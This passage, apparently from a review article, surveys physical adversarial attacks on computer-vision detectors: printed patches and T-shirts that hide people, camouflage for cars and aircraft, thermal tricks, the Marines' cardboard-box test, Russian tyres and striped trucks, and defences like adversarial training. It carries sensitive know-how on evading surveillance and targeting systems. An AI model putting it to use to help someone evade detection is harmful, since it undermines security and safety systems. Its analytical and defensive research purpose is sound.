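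People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in build, clothing and posture. *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) tries to hide them with a patch printed on cardboard and held in front of the body. The patch is trained to lower the score of the most confident candidate box, since one surviving box is enough for the detector to report a person. Bagley and colleagues retested the patch by pasting it onto photographs of people. They counted whatever each detector found in the unaltered photographs as correct, so each detector's average precision started at 100. The patch cut the average precision of YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, to 25.0, while a patch of random colours cut it only to 92.2. With the Thys patch, the average precision of seven other detectors fell to between 33 and 81.

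In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added wrinkles to the conditions in T because cloth, unlike cardboard, does not stay flat. They modelled the wrinkles with a smooth mathematical warp called a thin-plate spline. Their shirt hid people from YOLOv2 in 74 per cent of digital tests and 57 per cent of physical ones.

### Simulated and filmed results since 2025

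Recent work covers more kinds of object and more detectors, but the strongest results still come from tests run on computers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), like the work of Bagley and colleagues, describes patches that hide people. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe camouflage for the whole body of a car. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage that hides aircraft from detectors that search aerial images.

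| Study | Object | Result on a computer | Result with a physical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | Person | Average precision cut from 100 to 16 on the attacked detector, and to 34–78 on seven others | Weaker and erratic on cardboard figures at 2–9 metres |
| Yan and colleagues | Person | Average precision cut from 100 to 1–28 on eight attacked detectors | Worked at 0.5–1.5 metres, to a varying degree |
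| Liang and colleagues | Car | Average precision cut from 90 to 2 on the attacked detector, and to 6–28 on five others | Weaker on a 1:24 model car |
| Liu and colleagues | Car | Success rate of 77–82% | Success rate of 66–73% on a 1:18 model car |
| Guo and colleagues | Aircraft | Success rate of 71–95% on 407 aircraft | Hid four of four model aircraft from one fixed camera |

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they report the same measure for both settings. Their success rates were 9 to 11 percentage points lower with the model car than in the simulator, a modest loss that they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and photographed scenes. But a 1:18 model of a family car is only about 25 centimetres long, and photographing a clean model at close range avoids the mud, haze and large curved metal panels that the pattern would meet on a full-sized car.

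#### Patches on people

Bagley and colleagues ran the best controlled physical test. Patches are difficult to compare on real people because their poses vary, so the team placed a digital screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities and showed each patch in the same position. A black screen and a patch of random colours served as controls. The team's own patches had larger areas of uniform colour, which are better preserved when the patch is shrunk, and outperformed the Thys patch at most distances.

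All the computed patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the scores also fluctuated in ways the team could not fully explain. Real people who turned, stepped sideways or stretched out their limbs remained detectable in most of these poses. The team also physically tested the patches on detectors other than the one they were designed to attack, and wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". This is useful to know because researchers in this field seldom publish failures, and a real intruder would usually be attacking a detector he has never seen. A screen also avoids two difficulties of a worn pattern, because it has no ink and doesn't crease.

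Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a print 24 centimetres square, and ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. They describe the longest distance, 1.5 metres, as far-range for surveillance. Most security cameras are farther away than that, and the print would have to be 1.6 metres wide to look as large from 10 metres. Twenty trials per combination are also few, since even 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 per cent.

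Digital scores also vary between laboratories. Yan and colleagues measured an average precision of 5.7 for the Thys design on YOLOv2, while Bagley and colleagues measured 25.0 with the same detector and dataset, probably because the teams trained, sized or placed the patch differently. With this much variation, small differences between methods from separate papers mean little.

#### Camouflage for vehicles

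A flat patch on a car door disappears from view when the car turns, so adversarial patterns for vehicles usually cover the whole body. Both teams that worked on cars optimised their patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator, which let them test hundreds of viewpoints.

The viewpoint strongly affects how well the camouflage works. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, the attacked detector's average precision on the painted car was 12.5 from ground level and zero from 15 degrees upwards. They attribute this to the tyres, which carry no pattern and help the detector recognise a car from the side. Liu and colleagues also found that low side views were the hardest for an attacker. Such camouflage should therefore work better against a drone than against the car behind. However, the zero from very steep angles is weaker evidence of the camouflage's effect, because at 60 degrees the detector scored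 only 45 on the unpainted car.

Distance also makes the results hard to interpret. In Liang and colleagues' photographs of their model car, the detector did worse as the camera moved away, whereas Bagley and colleagues' patches mostly became less effective with distance. The two results may be compatible, because a distant car is hard to detect even without camouflage. A low score at long range therefore doesn't show that the pattern worked unless an unpainted car at the same range scores much higher.

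Earlier designs don't always work well when other researchers test them. DAS, a 2021 design, lowered the detector's score only from 90 to 87 in tests by Liang and colleagues. Success rates also depend on how a study defines success. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the car's confidence score falls below 0.5, so a car that scores 0.45 counts as hidden even though a system with a threshold of 0.3 would report it.

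Some systems run several vision models on the same image, such as a detector and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. This offers limited protection. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues optimised one camouflage against both kinds of model. It cut the detector's average precision from 93.8 to 46.6, and the overlap between the segmentation model's outline of the car and the actual car from 83.8 to 37.9 per cent.

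#### Aircraft seen from above

The attack by Guo and colleagues uses four small squares of plain colour per aircraft, which are easy to print and lose little detail when they shrink. It is a black-box attack that repeatedly queries the detector. When random noise replaced the computed squares, at least 88 per cent of the aircraft remained detectable, so covering part of an aircraft does not by itself explain the attack's effect.

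For the physical test, the team stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft and photographed them from one fixed position. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colours and positions were slightly off. But a method that works only half the time would still succeed on all four models one time in 16. The test also leaves out most of the differences between a tabletop and an airfield seen from a great height, including haze, moving shadows and coarser image resolution.

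### Patterns for infrared cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so ink as warm as the surrounding cloth hardly shows. Attacks on such cameras need materials that change the apparent temperature. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists infrared clothing, stickers, small heated bulbs and other heated items that people can wear.

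Many night-time systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one. To fool both, an attacker needs one object that works as both a colour pattern and a heat pattern, and a change that improves one may spoil the other. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite work showing that such combined patches are feasible, though this does not show that they are reliable. They also note that success against a colour camera does little to predict how a combined system will perform.

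Researchers have also described clothing with an adversarial pattern that the wearer can switch on by heating it, which affects testing. A guard and a detector may both find nothing unusual about such a jacket at the entrance, because the wearer can heat it after getting inside.

### Commercial cars and the memory of a sign

Road signs are the best test of whether these attacks work outside the laboratory, because anyone can buy a car that reads signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They do not name the models, but estimate that the tests cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023.

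The team reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from detectors. To check the reproductions, they tested them on the academic models that the original papers attacked. The attacks succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with the published 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent. The team then tried to hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs from the four cars, using patterns computed on publicly available models.

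Only two of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model had any effect, a success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. However, at least one pattern worked every time on one function of one car, although the paper that introduced it had reported a transfer rate below 20 per cent. An attacker who puts a pattern on a random sign will probably not affect most passing cars, but a vulnerable car that passes it daily could miss the sign every time.

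Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is how the cars store signs after detecting them. An ordinary tracking program discards an object less than about three seconds after losing it, but the commercial systems store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it. A pattern meant to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a pattern meant to create a false sign has to succeed only once.

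The road tests alone cannot prove that memory made the attacks fail, since a pattern that never fools a car's detector fails with or without memory. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by re-scoring earlier attacks in which the attacker knew the model's internals, so the patterns did not have to transfer from another model. Some of these attacks had success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent by the usual measures, but 6.6 per cent or less once memory was taken into account.

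This partly supports Lu and colleagues. Their point that a car's camera captures a sign many times applies even more strongly to a system that retains information from earlier frames. But if they meant that no pattern could survive a change of view, they were wrong, as the turtle experiment showed months later.

### From one frame to a whole approach

The arithmetic is simple. If a pattern hides an object in frame i with probability pᵢ, and the frames are independent, then

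P(hidden in all n frames) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a pattern hides a person in 70 per cent of frames, the chance that it hides them in all of ten independent frames is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. More frames help an attacker who uses a false sign, however. If the sign fools the detector in only 10 per cent of frames, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

Success in one video frame is usually correlated with success in the next. At 25 frames a second, ten frames last less than half a second, in which a walking man barely changes his angle to the camera, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose the pattern hides him in 95 per cent of frames on the half of days when the light favours him, and in 45 per cent on the other half. The overall rate is 70 per cent, but his chance of staying hidden for all ten frames is (0.95¹⁰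 + 0.45¹⁰)/2, or about 30 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if the frames were independent. If the pattern always worked in either all ten frames or none, the chance would be 70 per cent. The per-frame rate alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an intruder would get through.

The outcome also depends on how many detections the system needs before it reacts. Many operators would not want an alarm for every single-frame detection, because false alarms would swamp the guards. With ten independent frames and the same 70 per cent pattern, the results are:

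| Detections needed for an alarm | Chance that the person gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 frames | 2.8% |
| 3 of 10 frames | 38% |
| 5 of 10 frames | 85% |

The same pattern barely works against the first system but is very effective against the last. A rule that reduces false alarms for guards therefore also helps someone in a patterned shirt evade detection.

Adversarial patterns are harder to test against surveillance systems that follow people from frame to frame. A tracker can keep following someone through a few missed frames, which helps the defender. But Dela Cruz and colleagues note that it can also fail in ways that a count of missed boxes does not capture, such as by giving one person's identity to another. To find out whether a pattern defeats such a system, an experimenter has to film complete approaches, with and without the pattern, and record what the system does in each.

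## Concealment, disguise and decoys

Hiding under an object takes less equipment than printing an adversarial pattern, which requires a computer, a model to attack and suitable lighting. The two Marines who approached a sensor under a cardboard box guessed that a system built to detect people would not classify a box as a person. The same approach works against many detectors. Nearly all person detectors rely on heads and limbs, so someone who hides theirs does not need an attack that transfers from one model to another.

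### Covering, changing and inventing evidence

Concealment removes or covers the visual evidence that an object is there. Disguise changes an object's appearance so that viewers take it for something else, or for nothing of interest. A decoy is a fake object meant to pass for a real one. People use concealment and disguise to cause misses, and decoys to cause false alarms. Unlike adversarial patterns, all three predate computers and require no knowledge of the model.

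Some objects both conceal and disguise. A box that covers a person completely conceals them, but it may also pass for rubbish. One way to decide which description fits better is to imagine the object somewhere it doesn't belong. A man behind a cut fir tree in a car park is still mostly covered, but a human guard would not be fooled because trees don't grow there, so the tree works mainly as a disguise. A camouflage net that blends into the ground is concealment, but it becomes a disguise if a crew props it into the shape of a haystack.

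A truck painted with black and white stripes is harder to classify as concealment, disguise or decoy. The stripes cover nothing, and they make the truck easier for people to see. If they work, they stop a detector from recognising the truck, so they are a disguise meant only for machines. The same stripes would be an adversarial pattern if somebody had computed them to fool a model, and nobody could tell the difference by looking at the truck.

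### The Marines' exercise

According to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, its Squad X programme developed sensors and robots for infantry on foot, partly so that a squad could detect threats as it moved. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, later described one of its tests to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who published the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

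The engineers wanted a system that could recognise people, which Root considered harder than recognising vehicles. He told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person with a weapon looks different again. For six days a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to train it, and on the seventh day they tried to beat it. The robot sat in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who could touch it without being detected would win, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023).

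Eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (300 yards in WashU's *The AI battlefield*, 2023). Two more shuffled up under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and walked towards the robot behind the branches, grinning. The press reports don't describe how the other three avoided detection.

They also leave out the model's name, its threshold, whether it processed single frames or video, and which sensors the robot had. Other Squad X prototypes had several kinds. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) mentions cameras and ground radar in tests with Marines in California, but not the game in the traffic circle. Stone, in *Knock, knock. Who’s there?*, quotes Root on a system that combined infrared scans, motion data and still images to judge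 whether something was a threat. If the robot in the traffic circle had radar or a motion detector, it may well have registered the moving box, and the fault would then lie in how the software combined the signals. A rule that requires both movement and a recognisable person would miss the box, while a rule that requires only one of them would report it but would also report moving dogs and plastic bags.

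The date is uncertain too. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, a forerunner of the later programme. According to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*, he moved to a senior post in another office in June 2019, so the test probably took place by then if he was still managing the programme. The spokesperson added that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures and had not read the book. The spokesperson's account supports the claim that such a test took place. All other details, including the score of eight out of eight, come from Root as reported by Scharre, and none of the retellings cites a technical report.

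### What the Marines' success proves

The published accounts mention no Marine who simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day, so the most important gap in the evidence is whether it would have detected one. Scharre writes that the system had learned to detect people walking, and that it failed because somersaults, boxes and trees differed from walking. This is plausible, but if the robot would have missed nine ordinary walkers out of ten that day, the tricks may have been unnecessary. A detector trained for six days on one squad could easily have done badly at a new spot or in different light.

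If Scharre is right about the cause, the somersaults are the clearest case of brittleness. The two Marines were in plain view, any guard would have recognised them, and only their pose was unusual. The 300-metre distance overstates the feat, however, because a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree field of view records a man half a metre wide as about 3 pixels at that range, too few for most detectors whether he is rolling or walking. The last 30 metres are a better test. At 1.5 metres and two seconds per somersault, they take about 40 seconds, or 1,000 frames at 25 frames a second. Even a detector that usually missed a rolling man had many chances to detect him, unless it required several detections in a row to report him.

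A person hidden inside a box is a different problem, because a single frame shows no part of the person. More training images of people would therefore hardly help. Developers could train the detector to report boxes as people, but it would then raise false alarms for ordinary parcels.

A human guard solves the problem by inference. Suppose that one in 1,000 boxes near the post has someone under it. Within a few minutes, an occupied box moves towards the post in nine cases out of ten, while an empty one does so in one case in 10,000, when the wind pushes it. The odds that somebody is inside a box that has just moved towards the post are then

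(1 / 999) × (0.9 / 0.0001) ≈ 9 to 1

or about 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show where the evidence lies. Before the box moved, the guard had almost no reason to suspect it. The movement made the difference, and a detector that treats each frame separately cannot measure movement. The guard also knows that cardboard doesn't giggle, which is no use to a system without a microphone.

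The man behind the fir tree is an intermediate case between the somersaulters and the box. His feet or face may have been visible, so better training on partly hidden people might have been enough to find him. If not, the tree's movement across the traffic circle could have given him away, since a moving tree is at least as suspicious as a moving box.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. He argued more generally that armed forces face opponents who keep changing their behaviour, so there will always be cases that the training data did not cover. The exercise illustrates this, since the Marines had spent six days with the system, knew what it had been trained on, and needed only a day to find ways around it.

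### Tyres on wings and painted bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with rows of old tyres on their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse the infrared seekers on cruise missiles Ukraine was acquiring, though some observers thought they might protect the aircraft from drones. These seekers compare infrared images taken near the target with stored ones. Tyres break up the smooth surface of a wing and may warm and cool at a different rate from the metal around them, so an aircraft covered in them might no longer match.

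The War Zone treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. At a September 2024 event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore called tyres on wings a classic unclassified example of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. This is informed testimony about an effect on models, but in the quoted remarks Moore did not give a test result, and she was not describing Russian orders or a particular missile. A seeker that matches stored pictures also works differently from a detector trained on thousands of examples, so a failure in one does not prove a failure in the other.

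At the same base, the Russians painted decoy outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac. At a naval base, they painted a decoy submarine and added a false sail, the tower on top of the hull. A painted bomber has the right outline from directly above, but it has no height and casts no shadow, so a second picture from a lower angle would show that it is flat.

Decoys and disguises can work better together than separately. Suppose that a seeker picks the object with the highest confidence score, and that a real bomber scores 0.8 and a painted outline of one scores 0.5. If the real bomber is uncovered, the seeker picks it over the outline. Covering the bomber with tyres might reduce its score to 0.4, but the seeker may still detect it and pick it if nothing else is nearby. If the outline is next to the covered bomber, the seeker picks the outline because it has the higher score.

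American commanders doubt that crude decoys will work for long. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be a waste of money because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. A convincing decoy would also have to imitate the aircraft's heat and radar signature and its pattern of life, such as the movement of crews and vehicles around it.

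A cheap decoy can be useful even if it is convincing only briefly. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the foam and plywood drones that Russia sends alongside armed ones. The decoys carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo, so they deceive radar rather than cameras. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, so the defender can lose money even by shooting one down. Maurin, who fought near Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, proposes using the same approach against automated recognition. He acknowledges that he has not observed its effect on classifiers, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake.

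### The striped trucks of 2026

In late May and early June 2026, pictures of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white patterns appeared on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, a zebra pattern of roughly straight lines and a swirling, leaf-like one. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. Ukrainian drones were then hitting trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. These drones included the US-made Hornet. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have already flagged, and the drone then flies to it by itself.

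The reasoning behind the paint is that the software was trained on pictures of dark green trucks. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training images would certainly affect the detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes make the trucks unlike the software's training data, and that the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. Neither said he had tested the tactic on a drone's software.

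Laboratory studies give some support for painting stripes on trucks. The networks that labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant relied more on surface than on shape, and stripes change the surface. Painting the wheels also makes sense, since Liang and colleagues thought that bare tyres had helped a detector recognise their camouflaged car. But their camouflage was computed, and the random patterns that Bagley and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used as controls had much less effect than computed ones. Those random patterns covered only part of the object, so painting a whole truck might have a larger effect, but the results make it unsafe to assume that it would.

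Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* object that the Russians are copying naval camouflage from the First World War. They argue that the naval paint misled optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances, while machine vision works on different principles. This is a fair criticism of the historical comparison, but it doesn't address Humphreys's argument, which depends on what was in the training images.

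#### People and thermal cameras

A person watching the drone's video is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else. Infobae, in a Spanish version of an *Economist* article, reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The stripes can therefore help mainly during the search, before an operator has looked at the truck.

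Even there, the stripes may do harm. Suppose that software finds 80 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of striped ones, while people find 50 per cent of plain trucks and 70 per cent of striped ones because the paint is so conspicuous. If software does a share *a* of the searching, the paint lowers the chance of detection by 0.4 × *a* and raises it by 0.2 × (1 − *a*), so it protects trucks only if software does more than a third of the searching. The real percentages are unknown, but the paint becomes more useful as drones do more of the searching by themselves. Newdick also points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Striped trucks would then be easier targets than plain ones.

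Painted stripes largely fail to affect thermal cameras, because an engine, an exhaust pipe and tyres warmed by driving look much the same to them under any paint. Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, suggests that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the pattern. But sunlight heats dark paint more than white, so faint stripes could appear in the thermal picture on a bright day and fade after dark. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect of the stripes depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

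#### How long a new pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. The developers have to retrain their model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which the Russians can change the pattern and force them to retrain again. Moore made the same point about tyres. If retraining takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day, the developers have gained very little.

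Whoever completes a cycle faster has the advantage. If the Russians introduce a new pattern every C weeks, and the Ukrainians need L weeks to collect pictures, retrain the model and update the drones, then

share of time the model is out of date = L / C, or all of it if L is longer than C

With a new pattern every ten weeks and a four-week delay, the model is out of date 40 per cent of the time. With Moore's six-month delay, it never catches up. The formula assumes that learning one pattern doesn't help with the next, which is probably too pessimistic. Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a simulated environment. They could give each simulated truck a different random paint scheme. Training on randomly repainted ImageNet images made a network rely more on shape, and the same might work for trucks. Repainting a whole fleet every few weeks is also a lot of work.

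Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to give details, and Infobae reports its claim that Ukraine was adapting faster. This may be true, but if the paint were working, Brave1 would have little reason to admit it. The Russians might keep painting trucks whether it worked or not, because paint is cheap.

Strike counts also cannot show whether the striped paint works. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi, a monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Estimating the paint's effect would require knowing how many of those vehicles were striped, how many striped and plain trucks were on the same roads, and how many of each the drones passed without noticing, which videos of successful strikes do not show.

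### What the losses of dazzle ships could not settle

The British navy faced the same statistical problem with dazzle paint in the First World War. The artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. Its high-contrast shapes were meant to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope, not to hide the ship. The submarine's commander needed to know the course and speed because he had to aim where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived.

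A small error in judging a ship's speed could make a torpedo miss. A torpedo travelling at 35 knots takes about 55 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, so if the commander misjudges the ship's speed by 2 knots, the torpedo arrives about 57 metres from the point he aimed at. If he aimed at the middle of a ship 120 metres long, the torpedo would strike close to the bow or stern, or miss.

An Admiralty analysis of 1918 compared dazzle-painted ships with plain ones:

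| | Dazzle-painted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

If the paint spoiled the commanders' aim, that could explain the second and third rows. The difference in ship size in the last row could also explain them, because a larger ship is a more attractive target and may survive a hit that would sink a smaller one. The Admiralty could not separate the effects of paint and size, and reached no clear conclusion about whether dazzle worked.

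Comparisons of striped and green trucks would have similar faults if crews painted the most valuable trucks first, or the ones on the most dangerous roads. A better test would be to drive the same truck along the same road with and without stripes and record how often a detector reports it at each distance. This would be much easier than an experiment with ships and submarines, but the reporting on the trucks doesn't mention such a test. It would also have to measure a different effect from the one Wilkinson wanted, because the commander knew he was looking at a ship, while the stripes on the trucks only work if the software fails to recognize a truck.

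### Research on finding camouflaged objects

Computer vision researchers have studied the defender's side of the problem under the name camouflaged object detection. Given a picture of a moth on bark, for example, the program assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the moth. It usually doesn't name the object, so the task is closer to segmentation than to detection, and another program would still have to decide whether the object is a soldier or an animal.

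Fan, Ji and colleagues created the best-known dataset, COD10K, in 2020. It contains 10,000 images, of which 5,066 show camouflaged objects, mostly animals. An older, smaller collection, CAMO, also includes soldiers and people in body paint. Fan, Ji and colleagues also built SINet, a network loosely modelled on how a predator hunts. It first searches the picture for areas where something might be hidden, then examines those areas to trace the object's outline.

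A simple measure of success is the mean absolute error, the average difference between the program's map and a correct one drawn by people:

error = (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + … + |pₙ − gₙ|) / n

where pᵢ is the program's value for pixel i, and gᵢ is 1 if the pixel belongs to the object and 0 if it does not. This can be misleading for small objects. If a moth covers 4 per cent of the picture, a program that finds nothing at all has an error of only 0.04. Researchers therefore also report a structure score between 0 and 1, which rewards maps that reproduce the object's shape.

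On the COD10K test images, SINet had a structure score of 0.771 and an error of 0.051. By 2024 BiRefNet, a network by Zheng, Gao and colleagues, had reached 0.913 and 0.014. Programs became much better at tracing hidden animals within a few years. But the standard test uses only the 2,026 held-back images that contain a camouflaged object, so the scores don't measure how often a program would report a soldier in an empty hedge. For a guard post, where nearly every frame is empty, the false alarm rate could determine whether the system is usable.

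These methods are better at finding a man behind a net or a fir tree than a man under a box, because camouflage usually leaves a faint outline or a slight mismatch in texture that a network can learn to detect, while a closed box hides him completely. Movement makes both easier to find. In 2020, Lamdouar and colleagues collected 141 videos of camouflaged animals and built a program that aligns successive frames to cancel the camera's motion, then picks out whatever still moves. An animal almost invisible in a still picture can stand out as soon as it takes a step, and so would a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle.

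## Defences and their limits

Most defences work against only one source of failure. Tracking movement between frames, for example, can expose a man under a box, but it does nothing against someone who edits a digital image. Researchers have concentrated on small perturbations of digital images, so the best-measured defences address a threat that is rare at a guard post.

### Training on attacked images

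*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* states adversarial training, or training on attacked images, as a minimum over the model's weights θ of a maximum over perturbations δ:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. J is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker chooses the perturbation in S that maximizes the loss, and training adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss. In practice, the program alternates between these two steps. It attacks a batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and then uses the new weights to attack the next batch.

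The program finds only an approximate maximum, so a better attack might still succeed. To test this, the researchers attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their own strongest attacks, and later scored 44 per cent on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

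The best results have improved a good deal since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the most robust model on each RobustBench list, beside the best model without adversarial training:

| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
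| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list classifies no images correctly under attack, so a score of 75.3 per cent is a large gain. But the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

The last column overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. When Bunzel compared models of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Training their best CIFAR-10 model, which sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into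 ten classes, used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small study, people scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer matched its original label. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from flaws in the test.

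Other parts of the test make the models look more robust than they are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound, since an undiscovered attack may lower it further. Measured accuracy already varies between known attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind all three models in the table, reports 78.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step gradient attack, about three points more than under AutoAttack.

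Making a model resistant to small perturbations does not make it classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet models labelled differently, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with them about half the time, but the design guarantees that average because every choice matches exactly one model in the pair. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These agreed with a person 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The images were still chosen to be hard, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

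### Defences that later attacks broke

Adversarial training became the standard defence partly because so many alternatives failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had broken most defences that lacked a mathematical guarantee.

Defences often fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a program might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them another way. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" and warned that it gives a false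 sense of security.

Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues showed that many defences tested this way still failed against better adaptive attacks. A developer who cannot break their own defence may therefore just not have thought of a strong enough attack.

In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard listed four published defences that classified between 0 and 1.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, hardly better than no defence. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences. All four still classified about 90 per cent or more of unaltered images correctly, so a buyer who tested them only on ordinary images would not have noticed the weakness.

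### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever attack anyone invents. Cohen and colleagues obtain such a proof by randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of an image x, adds fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy, and has the ordinary classifier f label them all. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent label:

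g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half, then no perturbation smaller than R can change the answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

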